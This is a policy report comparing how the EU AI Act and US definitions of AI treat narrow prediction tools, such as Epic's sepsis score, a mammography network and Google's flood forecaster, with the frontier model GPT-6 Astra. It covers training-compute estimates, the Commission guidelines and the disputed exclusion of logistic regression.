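# How legal definitions of AI treat narrow prediction tools and frontier models

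## Prediction tools, frontier models and the work a legal definition does

Legal definitions of artificial intelligence (AI) are the passages in statutes, regulations and executive orders that specify which software a rule covers. The European Union, the US federal government and several US states have each written their own, and these differ considerably. AI is hard to define partly because the term has to cover two kinds of software that share some mathematics but little else. A narrow prediction tool is trained or fitted to estimate one kind of quantity, such as a patient's risk of sepsis or a river's flow. A general-purpose model can competently do many different tasks, and companies build it into many products. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, though each law defines them differently.

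Four real systems show how far apart the two kinds are. Three are narrow tools: a hospital's sepsis score, a neural network that checks mammograms for cancer, and a neural network that forecasts river floods. The other is GPT-6 Astra, a frontier language model from the US company OpenAI. (A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training nudges those numbers, example by example, until the outputs come out roughly right.)

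### Training compute

Nothing separates the four more sharply than training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, which is a speed. People mix up the two constantly.) For language models and similar networks, a rule of thumb gives a decent estimate:

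training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a unit of data, usually a short word or a piece of one in text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. So a model with a trillion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those parameters count.

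### Three narrow tools

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model. The model uses the age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and procedures in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, which the software updates every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the method is penalized logistic regression. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and uses an S-shaped curve to turn the total into a probability. Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the outcomes in past records most probable. The penalty favours small weights, which helps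 keep the model from fitting random variation in those records.

By the rule of thumb, fitting a hundred weights with a hundred passes over a million patient records would take 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, or about a second of computing on a laptop. Epic's actual numbers will differ, but not by enough to affect the comparison with the other systems.

The score performed poorly when outside researchers tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared it with what happened in 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. This means that, given one patient who develops sepsis and one who does not, the score ranks the first higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the researchers' alert threshold, the score missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis patients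 (67%). It still raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations, and only about one in eight of those involved a patient with sepsis.

Epic disputed the findings, objecting that the researchers had picked a low threshold, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The objection is weak because a higher threshold would have cut false alarms but missed even more patients, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. A better explanation for the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's is that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently and Epic relied on billing codes, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* later pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and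 found an AUC of 0.65, which is close to Michigan's result and below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which replaces the regression with gradient-boosted trees (the sum of many small decision trees). At four US health systems, Wong and colleagues measured AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one. The new version is better, but staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

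The mammogram network has a much better record. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination, or to screening with AI support. The software analyses the X-ray images, assigns each examination to one radiologist or two, and helps them detect cancers. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so AI support increased detection without raising the rate of false alarms. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were somewhat rarer with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women), but the uncertainty is wide enough that the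 true difference could be zero.

Training an ordinary image-recognition network with thirty passes over a million high-resolution X-rays would take roughly 10²⁰ FLOP. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

*Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the river model behind Google's flood warnings at the time. The model takes in a year of past daily weather, the forecast for the coming week and fixed facts about the land upstream. The 2023 preprint of the same work, *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts*, lists rain, snow, temperature, air pressure and radiation among the inputs. The model doesn't take in river measurements, because most rivers have no gauge that could supply them in real time, but it was trained to match records from 5,680 gauges. It estimates the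 river's daily flow, with the uncertainty, for today and each of the next seven days.

Training took about ten hours on a single graphics processing unit (GPU). Even at the chip's top rated speed, that would have used less than 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Nearing and colleagues compared the model with GloFAS, the European Union's physics-based global flood system. For floods of a size expected about once every two years, Google's model did better at 70% of gauges. For ten-year floods, it did better at 49% of gauges and at least as well at 76%. Its five-day forecasts were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates. The scores were still low in absolute terms. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of warnings that were correct with the share of floods that the model predicted. For five-year floods, the model's average F1 score ranged from 0.21 in South America, its worst region,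 to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific, its best.

Google has since replaced that model with one that is as accurate seven days ahead as the earlier model was at five, according to Google's *How we're helping partners with improved and expanded AI-based flood forecasting*. Hunt (2026) writes in *Ask a Scientist* that coverage has reached 150 countries where more than 2 billion people live. Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally* acknowledges that some of the forecasts go only to researchers and experts, for places where Google has no data to validate them.

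*RiverFormer* (Ozer, Papp and colleagues, 2026) independently scored Google's 2024 forecasts at 1,033 gauges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's average flow. Google's median score was 0.56, against 0.16 for GloFAS. The paper's own model reached 0.59, too close to Google's score to say which is better. It has 2.3 million parameters and trained in about three hours on one GPU. Training took 300,000 steps of 2,048 examples, with about 100 tokens in each example, so the rule of thumb puts its training compute below 10¹⁸ FLOP.

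None of these figures measures lives saved. Nearing and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate that giving developing countries warning systems as good as those of rich countries would save 23,000 lives a year, but that estimate applies whatever software the systems use.

Google now also forecasts flash floods in cities, where there are hardly any gauges to provide training data. Zlydenko and Cohen (2026) explain in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* that Google instead used its general-purpose model Gemini to extract the places and times of past floods from news reports. The resulting forecaster is still a narrow tool, since it only predicts flash floods in a given area, but it could not have been built the same way without a general-purpose model.

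### A frontier model

OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on the EU market on 3 September 2026 and has since updated it as GPT-6.2 Astra. The model accepts text and images, produces text, and can handle a million tokens in a single request, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The text it produces can include computer code and commands to other software. OpenAI advertises the model for operating a computer, carrying out multistep workflows and producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations.

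The training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text, according to the summary OpenAI published under the EU AI Act. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calling it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. If 100,000 chips of that generation ran for three months at a third of their top speed, they would perform between 6 and 7 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). Because the duration and speed are assumptions, this estimate is good only to an order of magnitude. It is consistent with what outsiders know about comparable models. In a tally that predates GPT-6 Astra, the research group Epoch AI put the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute on this scale is at least a hundred million times what Google used to train its 2024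 flood model.

The available measurements of frontier models are mostly test scores. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (turning software flaws into working attacks). The skill ExploitBench tests is useful both to people who defend computer systems and to people who break into them. Everyday work is a harder test. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave GPT-6.2 Astra and five other models tasks drawn from its own research, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Nobody has tested GPT-6 Astra as a whole in anything like the Swedish cancer trial, and it's hard to see how anybody could, because there is no single outcome to count.

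### Scope and duty

A law about AI usually needs two kinds of definition. A scope definition, such as "AI system" in the EU AI Act, sets what the law covers. A duty definition, such as "high-risk system" or "large frontier developer", is narrower and identifies the systems or companies that have obligations. All four systems could fall within a law's scope while only one carried a duty. A hospital that runs a sepsis score can learn little from the scope definition alone. It also needs to know whether the score meets a duty definition, and what the duty is.

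A definition is over-inclusive if it catches systems that the rule is not aimed at, and under-inclusive if it misses systems that the rule is aimed at. One definition can be both. In 2020 Congress defined AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The Technology Policy Institute's *We Need a New Definition of AI* argues that this is both too narrow and too broad. A language model fits only if guessing the next word counts as a "prediction", but a reading that generous would also make a shop's "frequently bought together" box AI. The three narrow tools clearly fit the wording, so a rule about chatbots that used this definition would cover them too.

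Whether a definition is too broad depends on what the law is for. The same essay accepts that the definition suited the 2020 act, which aimed to coordinate and promote the federal government's work on AI. A loose definition does little harm in a law like that, but it became a problem when later proposals borrowed the wording for rules that impose costs.

### What a definition can attach to

Drafters can base a legal definition of AI on seven main features, alone or in combination. The tests below are simplified examples and do not come from any one statute.

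| Feature | Example of a test | Systems that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Uses machine learning | All four, if a fitted regression counts |
| Output | Produces predictions or recommendations | The three narrow tools; GPT-6 Astra on a broad reading |
| Use | Informs decisions about a person's health care | The sepsis score and the mammogram network; GPT-6 Astra wherever a hospital uses it that way |
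| Generality | Can competently do many different tasks | GPT-6 Astra |
| Training compute | Took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train | GPT-6 Astra, very probably |
| Tested capability | Can turn software flaws into working attacks | GPT-6 Astra |
| Size of the developer | Comes from a company with over $500 million in yearly revenue | GPT-6 Astra, Epic's sepsis score and Google's flood model, at least |

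Technique is probably the worst basis for deciding what a law covers. A law that exempted regression and covered decision trees would treat Epic's two sepsis models differently, even though they do the same job in the same hospitals. Output can work well when the output itself is harmful. MultiState's *What Is AI?* describes how New York outlawed intimate deepfakes without defining AI, by adding images "created or altered by digitization" to an existing offence.

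A definition based on use applies where the harm happens, which suits the sepsis score. It suits GPT-6 Astra less well, because the model has no particular use when training ends, and OpenAI can't list the uses its customers will find. A definition based on generality captures that difference directly. But generality is a matter of degree, and it is a poor guide to danger, since a specialised biology model may do only a few tasks and still worry people who study weapons.

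Training compute is attractive as a legal test because it is a number that the developer knows before release. Frontier models use a hundred million times as much of it as the flood model, so a compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which a law presumes that a model needs extra rules) doesn't have to be precise to separate them. Compute is a much less precise guide among large models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5, because it put more of its effort into the later stages of training. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects around 30 by the start of 2027. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that developers tend to keep a model's training compute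 secret, so outsiders often cannot check it.

Tested capability comes closest to what people fear, but somebody has to build the test and keep it hard enough. Once a model scores 100%, the test can't be used to distinguish it from a more dangerous one. The developer's size is easy to look up but provides no information about the software. A definition based on size alone would put Google's flood forecasts in the same class as Gemini, so size makes sense only alongside some other feature.

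### Blur

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, open their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) with an imaginary world where "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, cars, trucks and spacecraft. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks.

In this report, "blur" means the mistake of taking facts about one kind of system as facts about the other because one term covers both. A legislator makes this mistake by citing the Swedish cancer trial as a reason not to regulate GPT-6 Astra, or by seeking to require licenses for sepsis scores because a language model scored 100% on ExploitBench.

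Both halves of the definition matter, because a broad term is harmless by itself. Real traffic law often uses the word "vehicle", but cyclists do not need a truck driver's licence because the licensing rules depend on narrower classes. Similarly, an argument can mention hospitals in a debate about frontier models without involving blur. If a bill's duty definition would cover the sepsis score, a hospital that objects has read the bill correctly and is complaining about over-inclusion.

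## The EU AI Act's definition of an "AI system"

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, defines "AI system" in Article 3(1). General-purpose models have their own definition and chapter, but nearly all the Act's other duties, from bans to the rules for medical software, apply only to software that meets the Article 3(1) definition. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the law-firm blog Data Protection Report.

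### Seven elements

EU legislators took most of the wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and adds in a separate sentence that systems differ in autonomy and adaptiveness. The Act folds the two sentences into one and changes little else. This was deliberate. *Recital 12*, as the European Commission publishes it, gives legal certainty and wide international acceptance as reasons for staying close to such organisations' work. (The Commission is the EU's executive. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law. Courts use them to interpret it, but they create no duties.)

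The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split the definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very few systems.

| Element | Wording in Article 3(1) | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | "machine-based system" | Nothing that runs on a computer |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Tools that people operate entirely by hand |
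| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, because "may" makes it optional |
| Objectives | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Almost nothing |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Software that only follows rules people wrote, and some other software in the Commission's view |
| Output | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Almost nothing |
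| Influence | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Almost nothing |

The European Commission calls inference a "key, indispensable condition" of the definition. A spreadsheet that forecasts next year's sales by adding 3% to this year's meets the other conditions. It runs on a machine and has an objective. It is autonomous enough for the Commission, which requires only that a system produce an output by itself once someone has entered the inputs. Its output is a prediction, which influences the world when a manager orders stock based on it. But the spreadsheet doesn't infer, since a person chose the 3%, so it falls outside the definition.

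The EU definition adds "content" to the outputs listed in the US definition of 2020. Content plainly includes a language model's text, so the EU list settles whether language models count, which the US definition left open.

Engineers usually use "inference" to mean running a finished model on new data, but the term is broader in the Act. Under Recital 12, it also covers the ability to derive a model or an algorithm from data, and the Commission reads "infers how to" as referring to how developers build the system. A model can therefore meet the definition even if its developer fixed every parameter before deployment.

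Recital 12 lists two kinds of technique that enable inference: machine learning, and approaches that reason from knowledge encoded by human experts. The second kind is hard to reconcile with the same recital's exclusion of systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". Suppose that doctors write a rule that raises an alarm when a patient's temperature, pulse and breathing rate all pass fixed limits. It is unclear whether this system would be AI, because the Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI but elsewhere mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", without explaining how to tell the two apart. Data Protection Report found no obvious logic in the examples, and that criticism seems fair.

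### What the Commission leaves out

The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but they are the most detailed official interpretation available. They exclude four groups of software from the definition.

Basic data processing, such as a database query that finds last month's customers or a dashboard that charts sales, is easy to classify as outside the definition. Classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer quickly, are harder to classify. The Commission's guidelines exclude, for example, a chess program that looks several moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a formula, without having learned from any games. But the guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques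 that make software AI, and looking ahead through possible moves is a search method.

The Commission also excludes simple predictors, such as a forecast that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average. The exclusion seems right, but the stated reason is strange. The Commission excludes these systems because a basic statistical rule could match their performance. Taken literally, this would also exclude a large neural network that predicted no better than an average, and a developer could avoid the Act by proving that its system performed that poorly.

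The most disputed group is systems for improving mathematical optimisation, the search for values that make some quantity as large or as small as possible. The Commission excludes machine learning that speeds up or approximates an established method. One of its examples is a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and share out bandwidth. Another is a weather simulation in which a learned model replaces slow calculations of cloud physics or turbulence, while the physics model still produces the forecast.

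### Two ways to forecast a flood

Three of the four test systems clearly fall within Article 3(1). The Commission's examples include language models that learn to predict the next token, which covers a chatbot built on GPT-6 Astra. They also include diagnostic systems trained on expert-labelled medical images, which describes the mammogram network almost exactly. Google's flood network learned from weather data paired with gauge readings of river flow. This is supervised learning (training on inputs with the right answers), the first kind of machine learning that the guidelines discuss.

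A different flood forecasting system could fall outside the definition if engineers kept a physics-based model such as GloFAS and trained a network only to approximate its slowest calculation. The physics model would still produce the forecast, so the exclusion for weather simulations would apply, even though people receiving a warning could not tell which kind of system had produced it. The Commission reasons that this use of machine learning speeds up computation without changing how the system decides, but that is only partly true. A poor approximation of how water soaks into soil would make the forecast wrong, and the same exclusion covers machine learning that estimates the physics model's parameters, which changes the forecast directly.

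A network trained to imitate the whole physics model and then run in its place would be harder to classify. It approximates an established method, which points towards exclusion, but it also produces the forecast by itself. The guidelines don't resolve whether such a network is excluded.

### The argument over logistic regression

The first version of Epic's sepsis model is hard to classify because it is a logistic regression. Paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate long-established optimisation techniques, "such as linear or logistic regression methods".

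Many readers concluded that the Commission's guidelines exclude regression from the definition. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported for the news service MLex that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression at the request of the financial sector, most notably banks. Data Protection Report read the passage the same way and noted that insurers and lenders commonly use regression for underwriting and credit scores, which could count as high-risk if an AI system produced them. On this reading, Epic's first sepsis model is not an AI system, but its 2022 replacement, built from decision trees, is.

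The grammar of paragraph 42 gives this reading only weak support. The sentence excludes systems that speed up or approximate other methods, and it gives regression as an example of those methods. The next sentence counts against this reading, because there the Commission accepts that "those models" can infer but denies that they go beyond basic data processing. It isn't clear which models the Commission meant.

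The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that regression is excluded from the definition only when it is used to improve mathematical optimisation. ICCL relies on paragraph 45, which distinguishes adjustments that make a system compute more efficiently from adjustments to its "decision making models". Deciding who is eligible for public benefits involves the second kind of adjustment, so on this argument a regression used for that purpose is an AI system.

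Paragraph 45 is weak support for this conclusion because it concerns systems that adjust themselves automatically, and a sepsis score with fixed weights doesn't. ICCL has a better argument from Recital 12, under which inference goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". Any one of the three is enough, and fitting a regression is learning because the weights in Epic's score came from past patients' records, not from a person who chose them. The guidelines describe basic data processing as involving no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage, which excludes a fitted regression.

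Still, there is a serious case for the exclusion. Recital 12 is meant to separate AI from "simpler traditional software systems", and regression is a very traditional statistical method. If every curve fitted to data counts as AI, the definition covers a large part of ordinary statistics. Data Protection Report suggests that the Commission may have favoured long-established methods because the Act is concerned with new technologies whose risks people don't yet understand. The Commission does treat many years of use as a sign that a system is basic, a test that ICCL calls "bizarre". The sepsis score illustrates the problem with this test, because although regression is an old method, Epic's score had been on sale for about three years before the Michigan researchers showed how many patients it missed.

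The purpose of the Act also counts against the exclusion. Legislators listed credit scoring as a high-risk use, and it would be odd to do that while exempting a method that lenders commonly use for it. A court would probably treat the first sepsis model as an AI system. Until a court rules, a supplier who disagrees can cite the Commission's text.

### Sorting by use

Once software counts as an AI system, the legal duties that apply depend mainly on what people use it for. Article 5 bans certain practices, including some kinds of social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, generating realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Article 6 classes other uses as high-risk. Providers of these systems must, among other things, manage risks, check training data, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight. Article 50 requires transparency, such as telling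 people when they are talking to a chatbot.

Article 4 of the Act requires organisations that provide any AI system, or use one professionally, to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use such systems sensibly. The Commission's expectation that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act is therefore a slight overstatement.

A system can become high-risk through the product it belongs to. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two conditions for this. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product. Medical device law is on the list, and it generally requires an outside assessment for software that informs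 diagnosis or treatment. The mammogram network is therefore almost certainly high-risk, although RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reported that the draft guidelines don't specify types of device.

Epic's 2022 sepsis model would be high-risk under the AI Act in an EU hospital. Epic's older model uses regression, so if the disputed definition in Article 3(1) excludes regression, the Act would impose no duties for that model. Medical device law would still apply to both.

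An AI system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under critical infrastructure, *Recital 55* lists digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not flood defence. Google's public flood warnings are therefore not high-risk, even though their purpose is safety.

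A similar forecast could become high-risk if an operator connected it to certain equipment. The draft examples of high-risk systems in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* include software that links live water levels to lock management for road traffic, for instance when there is a risk of flooding, and software that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. Forecasts of energy demand are not high-risk under the draft. Software that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk either, partly because the operators decide how to respond and have other safeguards.

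GPT-6 Astra has no single use, so its classification depends on the product built on it. A general chatbot is mainly subject to transparency duties, while a product that used the model to rank job applicants would be high-risk. Under this part of the Act, the most capable of the four systems is therefore usually subject to lighter duties than the mammogram network. Legislators addressed the risks of the underlying model in a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

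### Does the breadth do any harm?

Companies have to work out which of their tools count as AI, and the unclear guidelines make that expensive. For high-risk and transparency duties, Data Protection Report recommends checking first whether the Act regulates the tool's use, and turning to the definition only if it does. Companies can avoid most of the work this way. One that only publishes river forecasts, for example, would have little need to consult the definition in Article 3(1).

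The literacy duty is the main burden that comes from the definition's breadth alone, and it is small. Breadth could matter more later, because the Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, as long as they belong to areas already on the list. Such an addition could cover more software under a broad definition than under a narrow one.

A scope definition that is too narrow does more damage than one that is too broad. The Act's duty definitions can still exclude a harmless tool that Article 3(1) covers, but no later provision can include a harmful tool that it misses, however sensitive the use. An exemption for regression would take many credit and insurance scores out of the high-risk class regardless of their effect on applicants. Banks may well have a reasonable complaint that the duties for credit scoring are too heavy, but legislators should address it in the credit-scoring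 entry in Annex III, where they can weigh the costs openly. Changing the definition of "AI system" would also exempt unrelated tools such as sepsis scores.

### The 2026 amendments

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules. The starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The EU's official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The mammogram network and both versions of the sepsis score therefore have no high-risk requirements to meet yet.

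The law firm Cooley notes that the transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. Companies whose systems were already on the market got four more months to add machine-readable marks to generated content. GPT-6 Astra was released in September, so it did not qualify for the extension.

Some high-risk systems could avoid the rules for much longer. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A sepsis score already on sale in 2027 could therefore stay exempt indefinitely, at least in private hospitals, if its design didn't change significantly. This gives companies a reason to avoid major redesigns, even though Epic's own score improved when the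 company redesigned it.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the amendments also narrowed the term "safety component", one of the main grounds for classifying a system as high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The new Article 6(1a), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes software used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission had already used home heating to illustrate the distinction. Software that adjusts a gas appliance to save fuel is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, but software that schedules heating around a household's habits is not, because a mistake would only leave people cold or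 raise their bills.

The amendments left Article 3(1) unchanged. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, which marks the amendments in the text, shows only a changed definition of "safety component" and two new definitions of company size. A new Annex XIV separates the two kinds of software that Article 3(1) puts together, with one set of codes for machine learning "excluding generative AI and general-purpose AI systems" and another for systems based on generative AI or general-purpose models. But the codes only record which kinds of system an outside assessor is qualified to examine.

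## The EU AI Act's separate definition of a general-purpose model

Chapter V of the EU AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, and Article 3(63) defines those models. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems, regardless of how the company puts it on the market. The definition mentions but does not require self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its training data, so nobody has to label the answers. It excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

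Article 3(63) classifies models by the range of tasks they can perform, whereas Article 3(1) classifies software by how it produces its outputs. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that generality refers to this range of tasks, so a general-purpose model need not be a frontier model. The Act puts the most capable models in a second tier with its own threshold and heavier duties.

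### A test that companies can check

The wording of Article 3(63) leaves a company guessing how many tasks make a wide range, and how well a model must perform them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that the article contains no specific criteria that companies could apply to their own models. The Commission also thought it impossible to list every relevant task and capability. It wanted something simple to check, because many companies have to work out whether the chapter covers them, and it settled on an indicative test with two parts:

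- The model's training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP.
- The model can generate language (as text or audio), or can generate images or video from text.

Code counts as text, and speech counts as audio. Both parts of the Commission's test build on the Act's recitals. Recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model. The Commission chose compute over a parameter count because compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number.

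The rule of thumb for training compute, which the Commission also uses, shows how much data a model with one billion parameters needs to reach the threshold:

10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.67 × 10¹³ tokens, or about 16.7 trillion

The compute threshold and the one-billion-parameter figure in Recital 98 can give different results. An annex to the Commission's guidelines estimates the training compute of eight unnamed commercial-scale models. One has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, so its estimated compute of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP falls below the threshold. Another has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which brings it to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, above the threshold.

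Exceptions can override the test's result in either direction. A model that passes is not a general-purpose model if it "exceptionally" lacks generality or can't competently perform a wide range of tasks, while a model that fails still counts as one if it is exceptionally general and competent.

### Large models that are still narrow

In its guidelines, the Commission applies the test to eight hypothetical models, each trained for one kind of work using 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. All eight fall outside the definition if they are as narrow as described, though for different reasons.

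| What the model does | Result of the indicative test | What keeps it out |
|---|---|---|
| Models weather or physical systems | Fails on output | The test, and its narrowness |
| Plays chess or video games | Fails on output | The test, and its narrowness |
| Transcribes speech | Passes, because it generates text | Only the override |
| Reads text aloud | Passes, because it generates speech | Only the override |
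| Raises the resolution of images | Passes, according to the Commission | Only the override |
| Fills in damaged or missing parts of images | Passes, according to the Commission | Only the override |
| Generates music from prompts and lyrics | Passes, because sung lyrics are speech | Only the override |
| Generates sound effects | Passes, because it can produce poor speech | Only the override |

The weather model is the most useful example for telling forecasting tools and frontier models apart. It was trained with plenty of compute, but it fails the second part of the test because it can't generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission treats the narrow set of tasks it performs as confirming this result. The same kind of weather model would still be outside the definition if it were trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

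This exclusion is also much clearer than the one for weather simulations in the guidelines on "AI system", which depends on whether a learned component sits inside a physics model. This one covers a forecaster that learned everything from data. A forecaster that also wrote its warnings as sentences would be less clearly excluded, since it would generate language. If it were trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, only the override would exclude it.

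The speech-transcription model is already in that position. The indicative test classes it as general-purpose because it was trained with enough compute and produces text, even though it can only transcribe speech. Its developer has to rely on the override and argue about "significant generality" and "a wide range of distinct tasks", the phrases that the test was supposed to make unnecessary. This argument should be easy for a pure transcription model, but it would be harder for one that also translated, summarised and answered questions about the recordings.

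The two image-editing examples are odd because the test refers to "text-to-image", and a model that sharpens a photograph starts from an image. Read literally, the test would exclude both models, and the override would be unnecessary. The Commission treats them as passing the test, apparently because they generate images. The models are excluded either way, but a developer of medical imaging software could reasonably wonder which reading to use.

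Six of the eight models need an override that the Commission describes as exceptional. The Commission chose the examples to illustrate the override, so they don't indicate how often real companies will need it. But they show that the output part of the test works much better for forecasts and games than for narrow tools that handle speech or pictures.

### Compute as a stand-in for generality

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but argues that developers can estimate it fairly easily and that nobody has yet offered a better measure that small companies could use. The Commission says it may take benchmark results into account in future.

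Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct measure in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that classifies models by their abilities. A companion paper, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, divides the definition into four domains: attention, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Evaluators would score a model in each domain and combine the scores into one measure of generality. This measure is closer to what Article 3(63) describes, and a transcription model should score badly on it without any override. But it requires running tests and deciding what score counts as "significant", whereas a developer can quickly multiply parameters by tokens.

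Even compute estimates are inexact. The Commission used hours of chip time to estimate that a billion-parameter model, one of eight in its annex, took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. By the rule of thumb, that much compute would correspond to about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest number the annex gives for any other model. Either the developer spent much of the chip time on something else or the chips ran far below the speed the Commission assumed. Developers may use either method, as long as they believe the estimate is within 30% of the true figure.

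The Commission's draft set the threshold ten times lower, at 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A one-billion-parameter language model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens would have reached it. The Commission said it raised the threshold because several models behind the draft figure came from universities and non-profit research groups, and so did not represent the models the Act should cover. That reason concerns who trained the models and has little to do with how general they are. The higher threshold is still defensible, because a lower one would have burdened many small developers, and the override can bring in a small model that turns out to be unusually general. The change does not affect the forecasting and medical tools, which are far below both figures.

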